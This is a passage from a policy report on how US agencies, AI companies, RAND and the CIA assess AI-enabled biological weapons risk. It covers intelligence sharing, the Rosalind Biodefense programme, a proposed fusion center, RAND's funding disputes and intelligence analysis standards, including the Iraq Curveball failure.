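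Clayton now chairs the force and holds the legal duties of the closed biosecurity center, so one official could in principle connect the intelligence with the policy, though Clayton must also run the rest of the intelligence community.

The warning system may miss some of the most relevant cases. The customers Anthropic described in September 2026 were working scientists, and a scientist can ask for help with dual-use research without hacking or jailbreaking anything. Unless officials add suspicious biological work to the list of things to report, companies will have to decide whether to report it.

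### How secret and commercial information moves

Suppose an informant tells a US intelligence agency that a foreign group has a laboratory but nobody who can work out why its experiments fail. An AI company could use this information to watch for customers who need that sort of help. But if the agency passes on the full report, a careless remark might reveal who the informant is.

Officials have two main ways around the problem. One is to give a few company employees security clearances, which let people see secret information after a background check. This takes a long time, and normally only US citizens qualify, while AI companies also employ people from other countries. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, an article for the website War on the Rocks, suggests clearing a small core of experts and admitting others to a single secret briefing when they need it.

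The agency can also write a less classified version of the report. Intelligence officers call this a tear line, because the less secret text was put below a line where a reader could tear it off. In this example, the agency might write only that some groups want help interpreting failed experiments. The company can act on that but can't judge how good the source was, so it may block too many ordinary biologists or ignore the warning because it looks vague.

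Information from companies raises different problems, because customers expect privacy and companies want to keep their methods from competitors. Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency now at the research organisation GovAI, proposes that companies report suspicious patterns, dangerous questions and answers, and what their models can do. They would not share proprietary information or logs that identify users.

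A company that is willing to share information may still have legal reasons not to. Export-control laws restrict the transfer of knowledge that could help someone make weapons, sometimes even to a foreign colleague in the same building. Hersman points out that a company could face fines or prosecution for passing on a dangerous finding, so staying silent is safer. Perversely, the legal risk grows as the findings become more alarming.

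Antitrust law, which stops competitors from colluding, can also discourage companies from sharing information with each other. Hersman thinks this problem is manageable. US authorities said in 2014 that companies could design information sharing to avoid antitrust problems, and a neutral body could collect anonymous data from each company so that competitors don't exchange it directly.

### OpenAI's briefings and Rosalind Biodefense

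Companies also go to the government themselves. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI's researchers decided that its models were close to the company's "high" level of biological capability, at which a model could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. OpenAI briefed the Trump administration and invited more than 50 government experts to its San Francisco headquarters that July to discuss AI for biological defence. A year later, the company was holding a series of briefings on biological risk with the White House and half a dozen agencies, according to an anonymous source cited in an article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer.

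In May 2026 OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense, a programme built around GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model restricted to approved users. As Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*, OpenAI pays for vetted outside developers to use the model to build tools such as outbreak forecasts and screening software. It also offers the model to selected US agencies and allied partners for work on early warning, diagnostics and treatments. The Energy Department's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is using the model with its supercomputers to design and evaluate medical countermeasures.

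The programme may well help defenders, and it gives government scientists regular experience with a strong biological model, but it is a poor substitute for a risk assessment. Livermore's scientists use the model for defensive work, so they have no particular reason to look for its most dangerous abilities, and their experience is weak evidence of how much it would help a novice.

OpenAI decides who gets access and on what terms. Buntz notes that it launched the programme about a week after Trump postponed an order that would have set up a government process for reviewing powerful models before release. Officials who depend on a company's briefings will tend to learn only what the company has thought to measure and is willing to discuss. The Energy Department's laboratories also face a possible conflict of interest, because several use OpenAI's models while the department takes part in TRAINS.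 A laboratory can be both a customer and a tester, but it would be wise to give the testing to staff whose research does not depend on the company's goodwill.

### Hersman's AI Threat Fusion Center

In July 2026 Hersman proposed replacing these improvised contacts with a permanent AI Threat Fusion Center, where cleared government and company staff would work with the same secret information every day. The center would combine intelligence about attackers with technical findings about models, starting with biology. It would run classified evaluations, take reports of suspicious behaviour from companies, judge which findings are too dangerous to publish and pass on warnings in a crisis.

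In June 2026, with no such body in place, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its most powerful models over their hacking abilities, and the company disputed the grounds. Hersman argues that the two sides lacked a shared set of facts and improvised the rules. She expects a similar dispute over biology to be harder, because biological attacks are so rare that officials and companies have little common experience to draw on.

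To win the companies' trust, she would give them a share in governing the center and some protection from liability. Officials could not use information from the companies to punish anyone through regulation or law enforcement. The center would also stay out of spying and domestic policing.

Much of what Hersman proposes already exists, spread across different government bodies. CAISI deals with the AI companies and chairs TRAINS, the Energy Department has secure laboratories, and Trump's June memorandum directed four national security bodies to form partnerships with AI companies. Hersman accepts this and says her center should fill gaps. She argues that no existing body combines the legal authority, the secure computers and cleared staff from both government and the companies.

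Her case for a new center that runs its own classified evaluations is weak. The center would compete with CAISI and the laboratories for the few people who understand both AI and biological weapons, and sharing better intelligence with CAISI and the laboratories would be quicker. Her case for a center that handles the daily exchange of secrets is much stronger, because CAISI was set up to run voluntary, unclassified tests, and intelligence agencies may be reluctant to send it their most sensitive reports.

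Legal protection is arguably more important than a new fusion center. Unless Congress changes the law, a company that fears prosecution under export-control law will be as afraid to report to a fusion center as to CAISI. Hersman concedes that this protection may require legislation. But if Congress passed it, the protection could cover reports made to an existing body.

Her wall between the center and the police would need an exception for urgent threats to life. If a company noticed an American customer who seemed to be preparing an attack, the FBI would need to know at once. Companies would want to know in advance how broad the exception would be.

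It is also unclear where the center would go. Hersman's model is the National Counterterrorism Center, which is part of ODNI. But in the same law that closed the biosecurity center, Congress repealed the director's authority to create new national intelligence centers, so Clayton could not simply set one up. ODNI has also been closing offices of this kind. Its cyber center gave monthly classified briefings to companies that run critical infrastructure, and The Cipher Brief reported that closing the center would at least reduce that work and might end it.

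The government could run a cheaper experiment by placing a small team of cleared biologists and intelligence analysts at CAISI or an Energy Department laboratory, and asking Congress to protect companies that report to the team in good faith. If companies and intelligence agencies still withheld their most useful information, that would be much stronger evidence for Hersman's view that the job needs a separate body.

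## RAND's role and the use of outside research organisations

US agencies that lack their own specialists in AI and biology can hire outsiders, borrow them or read what they publish. RAND serves the government in all three ways, but it also takes money from private donors to study questions it chooses itself. An official reading a RAND report needs to know which arrangement it was written under, because that affects who chose the question, whether the researchers saw classified information and who could stop them publishing.

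### A nonprofit with four government centers

RAND is a private nonprofit organisation that runs four federally funded research and development centers. These are privately managed bodies that government departments sponsor for years at a time. According to RAND, three of its centers serve the Pentagon and the fourth, the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, serves the Department of Homeland Security. Federal purchasing rules let such centers see sensitive government data that ordinary contractors would not, and in return require them to stay free of conflicts of interest. The government can change a center's manager. RAND ran a center on science and technology policy until 2003, when the Institute for Defense Analyses took over as manager, according to the *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers* (2026), maintained by NCSES, a statistics office in the National Science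 Foundation.

RAND's revenue in the 2025 financial year was $469.7 million, according to RAND's *How We're Funded*. Federal agencies supplied about 71% of it, gifts and foundation grants about 19%, and private companies less than 1%. The larger clients listed included the NSA, the FBI and Homeland Security's office for countering weapons of mass destruction. The CIA and ODNI are not on the list, though a public list would not necessarily include secret contracts.

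Much of RAND's work on AI and biology comes from its Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST), which is not one of the four federally funded centers. RAND built CAST on two earlier centers, one for technology policy and one named after the biologist Matthew Meselson. It says donors support much of CAST's research. Sella Nevo directs CAST, and Steph Guerra leads its biology team of biosecurity and biotechnology specialists, AI engineers and policy analysts. A separate group under Henry Willis works on biological risk and resilience, according to RAND's *Staff*.

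A CAST report on AI and biology was not necessarily requested by a government department, and the researchers had not necessarily seen intelligence. People who think of RAND as a Pentagon think tank may assume otherwise.

### How a RAND assessment comes about

A client can commission a RAND study, or RAND can start one itself. An agency that commissions a study pays for it, agrees the question with RAND and can supply secret material, but it may also have reasons to keep the results secret. CAST's researchers have more freedom to choose an awkward question when CAST starts the study itself, but no official has promised to use the answer.

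RAND discloses that the gifts funding its self-initiated study of August 2026 included money from the National Philanthropic Trust, given on the recommendation of Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has long treated advanced AI and pandemics as potential catastrophes. RAND says that clients and donors have no influence over findings or recommendations.

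Guerra's team could test open-weight models without a developer's cooperation, but researchers can test a company's unreleased model only if the company agrees. RAND hopes to test more unreleased models through *Canary*, a joint project with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI systems can do on their own. The Audacious Project, a philanthropic programme housed at TED, provides most of the funding. Jason Matheny, RAND's president, calls Canary the first RAND project to assess leading AI systems while they are still in development. If it works, officials could have an outside assessment before a model's release, when it is most useful, but the companies would still decide what the testers could see.

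Access to classified information depends on the person and the project. A 2025 RAND job notice for a biosecurity researcher on the AI evaluation team listed a Secret clearance, the level below Top Secret. But researchers with clearances do not necessarily use classified information in a study. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) states that RAND's January 2024 red-team exercise used no classified information and that clearances played no part in choosing the researchers. This made the study much easier to publish, but it also meant that the teams played invented attackers instead of ones drawn from current intelligence.

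RAND reviews its work in several ways. Under RAND's *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis* (2022), reviewers can apply the same standards when a project starts, while it is under way and when the authors have a draft. The final check depends on the type of publication, which readers can easily overlook:

- **Research reports** all go through peer review, according to the standard notice in RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), a report on protecting AI models from theft.
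- **Working papers** may appear before peer review. One is by Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure Artificial Intelligence Development*.
- **Expert insights** present their authors' perspectives on current policy questions.

Self-initiated research does not need a government client's approval before publication, but researchers may still withhold details. Mouton and colleagues left out those that might help an attacker. This was sensible, but it makes the study harder for outsiders to check.

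### Staff who move between RAND and government

Guerra's career shows how closely RAND and the government's testers are connected. She trained as a cancer biologist and joined the federal government about six months before the COVID-19 pandemic, which led her to work on biosecurity. She worked in the White House science office and then at NIST. She told RAND that at NIST she built up the government's capacity to evaluate AI models for national security vulnerabilities. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, she also led strategic partnerships at CAISI under both Biden and Trump.

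Someone with that background knows what a testing agency can realistically do and which officials need to hear about a result. Her service under presidents of both parties also makes it harder to dismiss her as a partisan. However, even honest former officials may judge their old agency's methods kindly or recommend measures that would enlarge it, because people tend to believe in what they have built.

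People also move from RAND into government and AI companies. In another job notice, RAND lists the National Security Council, the Commerce Department, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute among the places its former staff have gone. The part-timer RAND supplied to the White House is another example. The field is small, so the same names recur. Rebecca Hersman, who proposed the AI Threat Fusion Center, also co-wrote a RAND paper that year. *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* (Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini, 2026) uses five expert workshops to set out research priorities for the Pentagon. An official who consults RAND, CAISI and a former official may therefore be hearing from people who have worked together for years.

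### From "no measurable effect" to layered defences

RAND's publications seem to have moved from reassurance to alarm in under three years. In January 2024 Mouton and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between attack plans written with and without a chatbot. Late that year two RAND researchers joined Pannu and colleagues in arguing that existing efforts to test AI for biological risks fell far short. In 2025 Brent and McKelvey published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, whose title states its conclusion. By August 2026 Guerra's team was recommending nine layers of defence.

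| | January 2024 | 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Mouton and colleagues | Brent and McKelvey | Guerra and five colleagues |
| AI models | Available in summer 2023 | Three from 2024 | No new test of models |
| Question | Do teams write better attack plans with a chatbot than with the internet alone? | Can a chatbot guide a motivated user through difficult technical work? | Which safeguards would make a very large attack less likely? |
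| Answer | No measurable difference | Yes, so the risk has risen | Nine, used together |
| Type of publication | Research report | Expert insights | Research report |

Most of the apparent reversal between 2024 and 2025 could be because the researchers asked different questions. Mouton and colleagues compared people with and without a chatbot. Brent and McKelvey examined what chatbots told them, and argued that written guidance can replace more of the tacit knowledge needed to make a weapon than most assessors think. Both findings could be true of the same model, because a chatbot can give accurate guidance and still add nothing measurable to what a team finds online.

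Better models probably explain some of the change too. Mouton and colleagues warned that they had not measured how far the models of 2023 were from being useful, so their result was consistent with models becoming useful soon afterwards. But we can't tell from RAND's three publications how much the improvement in models mattered, because the method changed at the same time. Repeating the 2024 exercise with current models and the same scoring would be a much better test.

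The authors changed as well. None of the three who wrote the 2024 report wrote either of the later two publications, and Brent and McKelvey did not write the 2026 report. The work on defences has had more continuity. Aurelia Attal-Juncqua co-wrote both the August 2026 report and the working paper by Dettman and colleagues, who in September 2025 had proposed seven ways to reduce the risk. RAND's *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* describes how CAST and Helena, another organisation, brought 22 specialists to Washington in January 2026 to devise safeguards.

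Since the August 2026 report is a plan for defence, it neither confirms nor contradicts Brent and McKelvey. A government can reasonably prepare for a risk it has not measured, and Nevo argued in RAND's press release for building defences before anyone knows how fast AI will advance.

### The dispute over RAND's independence

In late 2023 Politico reported that RAND staff had helped to shape President Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results. According to *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023), a Politico newsletter, some RAND employees feared that their organisation had become a vehicle for effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. Many of its supporters prioritise preventing catastrophes from AI. The employees were worried about money from Open Philanthropy,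 whose main funders are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

The amounts of these gifts to RAND are public. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* records a gift of $5.5 million, and Open Philanthropy gave another $10.5 million in October 2023, partly for research on emerging technology. It also gave $14 million for biosecurity and $6 million for one of the centers that preceded CAST. The four gifts total $36 million, which is small compared with RAND's total income over several years but could matter a great deal to a few research teams.

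RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that the organisation exists to research and analyse important subjects and then share its work, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). Advising a government that asks for help is a large part of what think tanks do. It is less clear how much of Biden's executive order RAND wrote. A spokesperson said RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions, while Politico reported that RAND staff had supplied substantial written drafts.

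On December 14, 2023, six members of the House Science Committee, from both parties, wrote to NIST about plans to fund outside research for the new AI Safety Institute without an open competition. They did not name the recipients, but Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* reports that RAND was one, according to two people with knowledge of the plans. The lawmakers also cited a RAND report on AI and biosecurity as an example of work that had not been through academic peer review. RAND did not answer Politico's questions about a partnership. NIST said it was exploring a competitive process and had not made any decisions.

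Mouton and colleagues at RAND responded to part of the criticism in their January 2024 report. They quoted the House committee's call for "quantitative metrics, test methods, and accountability tools" and presented their exercise as helping to meet it. The exercise's random assignment and outside scoring were reasonable answers to the complaint about weak evidence, but they did not address the complaint about how NIST chose its partners.

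Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, made a broader attack in September 2024. In a letter posted by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), he told Matheny that Biden's order contained all six recommendations a RAND official had made to Congress the year before. He also listed Matheny as a member of the trust that oversees Anthropic, citing a year-old announcement, but Matheny had left the trust in December 2023. The matching recommendations are good evidence that RAND had influence, or that the White House already agreed with it, but not that a donor wrote them. Much of the rest of the letter concerned online censorship, which has little bearing on biological risk.

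The argument continued in 2026, when the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* used government records to show that Matheny, while at the White House, had recruited Ben Buchanan from CSET, a think tank Matheny had founded and which got nearly all its money from Open Philanthropy at the time. Buchanan said he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the President and senior White House staff. The article also points out that Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. In 2025 he moved his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He can no longer profit from it personally, though the charity presumably can.

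Nobody in these exchanges has produced evidence that a donor changed a RAND finding on biological risk. RAND published its most reassuring result in January 2024, soon after receiving millions from a funder worried about AI, which counts against the claim that donors dictate its findings. Donors can influence research more subtly by choosing whom to support. Open Philanthropy said it had been impressed by Matheny's earlier work, and then let him decide how to spend the money. As the Washington Examiner notes, donors often back people who already agree with them, which gives wealthy people's priorities more weight in policy debates even if donors give no instructions.

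That influence would mainly affect which subjects RAND studies. It may partly explain why CAST can afford a large programme on catastrophic biological attacks, while far more common smaller poisonings get less attention. Government money can have the same effect. RAND gets more than three times as much from federal agencies as from gifts and foundations, and it may hesitate to criticise a regular client.

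RAND's list of larger funders for 2025 does not include NIST, whose partnership with RAND had worried Congress. The only part of the Commerce Department listed is the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. This suggests that the AI Safety Institute did not become a major RAND client, though there may have been earlier payments, small ones or unpaid cooperation.

### How RAND compares with other outside organisations

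Officials can also turn to SecureBio, the National Academies or the Energy Department's laboratories. Like RAND, most of the laboratories are federally funded research centers under private management. The company Triad National Security runs Los Alamos, for instance. But a policy institute such as RAND has no equivalent of the laboratories' secure facilities and working scientists.

| Organisation | Access | Speed | Independence | Publication |
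|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Public models; unreleased ones if companies agree; secret material on some projects | About six months from the models tested to the January 2024 report | Relies on federal clients and private donors | Can publish its own studies; clients may limit others |
| SecureBio | Needs companies' help to test unreleased models | Fast once a test exists, because it can be rerun on each new model | Outside government, but needs companies' cooperation | Can publish scores and keep dangerous questions private |
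| National Academies | Mainly published research and expert testimony | Slow, often a year or more | Panels of outside experts, though an agency often pays and sets the task | Publishes most reports in full |
| Energy laboratories | Secret information, secure facilities and models that companies supply | Depends on secrecy rules and agreements with companies | Answer to the department; some also use the companies' products | Some open reports; sensitive results stay secret |

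An official who must decide within weeks about a model's release would get the most from an existing test like those SecureBio designs. The National Academies are too slow for that, but better at establishing what scientists broadly agree on. If the question depends on secret intelligence about a foreign programme, a national laboratory is the obvious choice. RAND is strongest when an official already has some evidence and wants to compare policies.

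Using two organisations is safer than using one, provided they reached their views separately. In April 2026, for example, CGSR (2026), a research centre at Lawrence Livermore, published the summary of a biosecurity workshop. According to the summary, the technology for strong deterrence and defence largely exists, but nobody has yet combined it into a layered system. RAND recommended something very similar four months later. The agreement is encouraging, but an official should find out how far the two groups consulted the same experts before treating their views as independent.

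### Checks before relying on an outside report

When an adviser brings a minister or cabinet secretary a report headed "AI increases biological weapons risk", a few hours' checking can prevent most of the likely mistakes.

- **Find the question the researchers actually tested.** The heading may claim more than the study could show.
- **Look up which models they used and when.** A report published this year may describe models that companies have since replaced.
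- **Check the type of publication and who reviewed it.** An essay and a peer-reviewed experiment can carry the same logo.
- **Ask who paid, who chose the subject and where the authors used to work.** This applies to government clients as much as to private donors.
- **Ask what the authors could not see or chose to leave out.** An official with a clearance may be able to read the missing part or get a government laboratory to check it.
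- **Look for a result that would have disappointed the funder.** An organisation that publishes such results has earned some trust.

Disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it. Sunita Sah, who studies such conflicts, told a National Academies workshop that disclosure improves advice only where advisers already expect to put the client or the public first (*Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research*, 2023). So if the decision is costly or hard to reverse, the official should pay a second group, with different funders, to try to prove the report wrong.

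## The CIA's role: assessing who might attempt a biological attack

RAND and other outside groups can measure how much an AI model helps a volunteer, but they can't find out whether anyone is trying to build a biological weapon. Intelligence agencies do that work, and the CIA does much of it abroad. Its officers recruit informants in other countries, and its analysts combine the informants' reports with intelligence from other agencies. The CIA has published very little about AI and biology. Its public record on biological weapons is much longer, and includes one of the worst errors in American intelligence, the 2002 judgment that Iraq had such weapons.

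### What model tests leave out

Tests of AI models start with an imagined attacker, while intelligence officers look for real ones and try to learn what they want, what they have tried and why it failed. These failures are especially useful for judging the risk from AI, because a chatbot is most dangerous if it helps people overcome whatever stopped earlier attackers.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, and in the early 1990s its members tried repeatedly to make biological weapons. Those attempts caused no known deaths. The cult turned to nerve gas, which it used to kill 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed imprisoned members for a 2011 CNAS study, thought that a lack of tacit knowledge helped to explain the biological failures. If so, a chatbot that repeated textbook material would have helped the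 cult little, but one that could work out why an experiment had failed might have helped more. People who design tests of AI models can use this history to choose their tasks.

In a New York Times analysis summarised by the Greek news site Enikos, Thomas Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, points out that nobody knows how many biological plots failed, how many the authorities stopped and how many the plotters abandoned as too difficult. The distinction matters for assessing AI because, with a chatbot's help, plotters who gave up because the science was too difficult might have succeeded, but it would have made no difference to those the police arrested.

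Intelligence can also show whether violent groups use AI at all. Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher, interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian militant group Boko Haram for a study published in July 2026. She found that the group had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives. The study is evidence that violent groups will adopt AI, but none of its findings concerned biological weapons or suggested that Boko Haram wants them.

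The CIA collects foreign intelligence and has no police powers, so it is poorly placed to detect an attacker inside the United States. After letters containing anthrax killed five people there in 2001, the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist in the government's biodefence programme. Finding someone like Ivins, or an American novice using a chatbot to plan an attack, is mainly the FBI's job. The CIA is better placed to watch foreign governments and organised groups abroad.

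### From a first clue to a written estimate

Suppose a foreign institute that has published research on a dangerous virus stops publishing it. The institute may have run out of money, taken on a secret vaccine contract or started work on a weapon. Intelligence officers would first collect more information to find out which. Satellites might photograph new buildings, the NSA might intercept messages, and the CIA might look for an informant who knows the staff.

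Officers then have to judge the sources. An informant may have seen the laboratory or only heard about it secondhand, and may want money, asylum or revenge. Officers also check whether two reports come from separate sources, because a single rumour can reach Washington by several routes and look like confirmation. Collectors often keep an informant's identity from the analysts who read the reports. This protects the informant, but it can hide facts the analysts need to tell whether the informant is lying.

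The next step is all-source analysis, in which analysts compare the intercepts, photographs, informants' reports and published science. Good analysts also write down the innocent explanations and ask what evidence would distinguish them from a weapons project. For instance, a vaccine project might need the same building as a weapons project, but it wouldn't need an artillery unit.

Analysts at other agencies then comment on the draft. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) has medical specialists, and the Energy Department's intelligence office can consult scientists at the national laboratories. The CIA can publish its own assessment, but on the most important questions ODNI's National Intelligence Council produces a National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' most authoritative joint judgement. Representatives argue over the text, often line by line, and an agency that still disagrees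 can record its dissent. A minister or president should read the dissents first, since they show where the evidence is open to dispute.

### What "likely" and "low confidence" mean

Analysts are rarely certain, so they need a consistent way to say how likely something is. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which ODNI issued in its current form in 2015, assigns percentages to the words they use for likelihood.

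| Terms analysts may use | Chance |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely; probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% |

The ranges can surprise people who read the words in their everyday sense. If analysts call it "unlikely" that a group will attempt a biological attack, they may mean a 40 percent chance, which is high for an event that could kill millions. The scale does not include "could", "may" or "might", so an analyst who writes that AI "could" help a terrorist has not given a probability.

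Analysts rate their confidence separately, usually as low, moderate or high, based on how good the evidence and reasoning are. An analyst with a well-placed informant inside a group might judge with high confidence that an attack is unlikely, which is a reason to spend money elsewhere. If nobody has an informant there, another analyst might reach the same judgement with low confidence, which is a reason to find one.

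Readers easily confuse likelihood with confidence, as many did with the CIA's view of the origin of COVID-19. In January 2025 a spokesperson said the agency had low confidence in its assessment that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one. This meant that the evidence favored a research-related origin but was weak. Many people heard only that the CIA now believed the virus had come from a laboratory. Directive 203 tells analysts not to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, probably to avoid this kind of confusion.

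### Clear Vision and Bacchus

The CIA and the Pentagon have sometimes built things themselves to learn what an attacker could do. *The New York Times* revealed two such projects in September 2001. In Clear Vision, which began in 1997, the CIA had a Soviet germ bomblet copied and tested without live pathogens to learn how well the design worked. In Bacchus, the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency set up a small production plant from commercial equipment and made a harmless substitute for a biological agent. The agency wanted to know whether a terrorist could do the same and whether the work would leave signs that intelligence officers could detect.

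Both projects answered questions that no informant could have settled. But like Casagrande's box of test tubes, they were the work of professionals, so they are much less useful for judging what a cult or a lone beginner could do. Bacchus was still the more useful of the two for assessing terrorism, because its team deliberately limited itself to what an outsider could get.

Clear Vision also caused a legal argument inside the Clinton administration. The Biological Weapons Convention allows countries to keep small amounts of pathogens for protective purposes, but its ban on weapons and delivery equipment has no such exception. The CIA's defenders said the bomblet was for defence and lacked parts needed to work as a weapon. Critics replied that the United States would object if another country did the same.

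### The CIA's 2003 warning about biotechnology

In November 2003 the CIA published "The Darker Bioweapons Future", a short paper summarising the views of a panel of life scientists that the National Academy of Sciences had convened for the agency. The panel thought that genetic engineering could eventually produce agents with worse effects than any known disease.

The panel's more useful warning was that knowledge of biology was spreading so quickly and widely that the traditional ways of monitoring weapons programmes could prove inadequate. A nuclear programme needs rare materials and large plants that satellites can often see, but dangerous biological work can look the same as ordinary research. The scientists expected intelligence agencies to depend more on human informants and on a closer, perhaps different, relationship with biologists.

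The paper gives no probabilities or dates, so nobody can score its predictions as right or wrong. The novel weapons it forecast have not appeared, at least publicly. Its advice about method has held up better, although the year before the paper, the agencies had relied on a human informant for a biological question and got the answer badly wrong.

### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

In September 2002, as Congress prepared to vote on a war with Iraq, members of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for a National Intelligence Estimate on the country's weapons. Such estimates normally take months, but George Tenet, who then led both the CIA and the wider intelligence community, had it ready in about three weeks.

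*Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*, the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, stated that Iraq had biological weapons and that all the main parts of its programme were active. It assessed most parts as larger and more advanced than before the 1991 Gulf War. It also stated that Iraq had mobile plants for making biological agents, which inspectors would struggle to find, and gave even odds that the programme included smallpox.

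The intelligence agencies' suspicion of Iraq was reasonable at the start. Iraq had run a biological weapons programme in the 1980s, hidden it from UN inspectors and admitted its extent only in 1995. After the inspectors left in 1998, the agencies had little new information. Analysts who had seen Iraq lie before tended to treat a lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq had become better at hiding its programme.

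An Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball by American officials, seemed to fill the gap. He had reached Germany in 1999 and told German intelligence that he had worked on mobile biological weapons plants. The Germans would not let the Americans question him, but sent accounts of his interviews to the DIA, which circulated almost 100 reports without checking whether he was truthful. His story was technically detailed and fitted what analysts already believed, and they grew more confident as the reports arrived.

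There were warnings about Curveball. The only American official to meet him before the war thought he had a hangover and was surprised that he spoke good English, because the Germans had said he spoke none. In late 2002 a German official told a senior CIA officer that Curveball might be inventing his story. Some CIA officers passed on their doubts, but analysts defended him because the details seemed right. The supporting evidence was also poor. The DIA had labelled another informant a fabricator in May 2002, but nobody withdrew his report, and the estimate included it.

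On February 5, 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell described the mobile plants to the UN Security Council. The invasion began the next month, and the teams that searched Iraq afterwards found no such plants. CIA officers first questioned Curveball themselves in March 2004, and the agency withdrew his reports that May. In 2011 he told *The Guardian* that he had lied because he hoped to bring down Saddam Hussein.

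President Bush's commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction, led by the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb, reported in March 2005. It found that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons. Virtually all the information on mobile biological plants had come from Curveball. The commission blamed the DIA for failing to vet him, analysts for relying on him too heavily and CIA managers for failing to tell policymakers about the doubts. It found no case in which political pressure had made analysts change a judgement, though it said the atmosphere they worked in did not encourage scepticism. The commission had no authority to examine how politicians used the intelligence.

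Agencies exaggerated the threat from Iraq, but the same commission found that they had underestimated al-Qaeda's biological work in Afghanistan, the extent of which emerged after the 2001 invasion. Some defectors have also been reliable. Vladimir Pasechnik, a Soviet scientist who defected to Britain in 1989, gave a largely accurate account of a huge secret weapons programme that Western agencies had failed to grasp. His story must have sounded about as shocking as Curveball's, but British officers could question him at length, and a second senior defector, Ken Alibek, later backed him up.

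Directive 203 contains some of the remedies. It requires analysts to describe how credible their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternative explanations. In December 2025 the U.S. Congress strengthened the training in these standards. The training must now be a separate course and cover how to report bias or political pressure. Congress also required an annual survey of staff about analytic objectivity. These measures make it easier for analysts to speak up when they have doubts, but they can't give analysts access to a source when they lack it.

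### Biology and AI in the March 2026 threat assessment

US intelligence agencies publish an annual joint report on the main threats to the United States. According to the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *The US Intelligence Community’s Report* (2026), the CIA, the NSA, the DIA and the FBI helped prepare the latest edition, which ODNI coordinated. The agencies present their judgements jointly, so a reader can't tell which judgements on biology came from the CIA.

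*2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* (Kozlowskyj, Kozlowskyj, 2026) describes the 2026 assessment as the first with a section on technology, covering AI, quantum computing and computer chips. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) found that AI had a much more prominent role in the assessment than in 2024 or 2025.

Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, summarised the assessment for senators on March 18, in a statement published by ODNI (2026). She said that the threat from advancing chemical and biological warfare capabilities was growing, and that North Korea has biological weapons capabilities and might use them in a war or a clandestine attack. Separately, she said AI "has the potential to aid in weapons and systems design", but she never connected AI with biology.

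"Has the potential" is not on the probability scale, so senators could not tell from the statement how likely such help is, or for which weapons. Gabbard was more specific about hacking, where she could point to an August 2025 extortion campaign in which the attackers had used an AI tool. No comparable case in biology was public at the time.

Earlier assessments came closer to linking AI with biological threats. The National Defense University quotes a warning in the 2024 edition that rapid advances in fields such as bioinformatics and genome editing could enable novel biological threats. According to Defense One, the agencies also said in that edition that AI might help develop new chemical weapons.

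Gabbard's silence on AI and biology is only weak evidence that the agencies think the danger is small. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) focuses on direct, serious threats in the following year, so it might omit a danger that analysts expected in three years. Officials may also have covered the subject in classified briefings. ODNI was also closing its biosecurity center at the time, and a subject with fewer specialists could easily have been left out of a short speech.

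### How much is known about state programmes

Public statements about foreign biological weapons vary in certainty. Andrew Weber, the former Pentagon official who reviewed Anthropic's findings, told The New York Times it was a fact that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop prohibited weapons. The State Department's 2024 arms control compliance report stated firmly that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes, but expressed only concern about Chinese research with possible weapons uses. At the biosecurity workshop that CGSR summarised in April 2026, participants were more aware than two years earlier of how uncertain the supposed knowledge of state programmes was.

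Specialists also disagree about whether better biotechnology will lead governments to start new programmes. Cross and Carus (2025), in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, argue that it won't do so automatically, because a government must also want the weapon and accept the risk of discovery. The annotated reading list from CGSR (2026) lists their paper alongside work by Kadlec, who regards the spread of high-containment laboratories and secretive state-linked research as a security problem in its own right.

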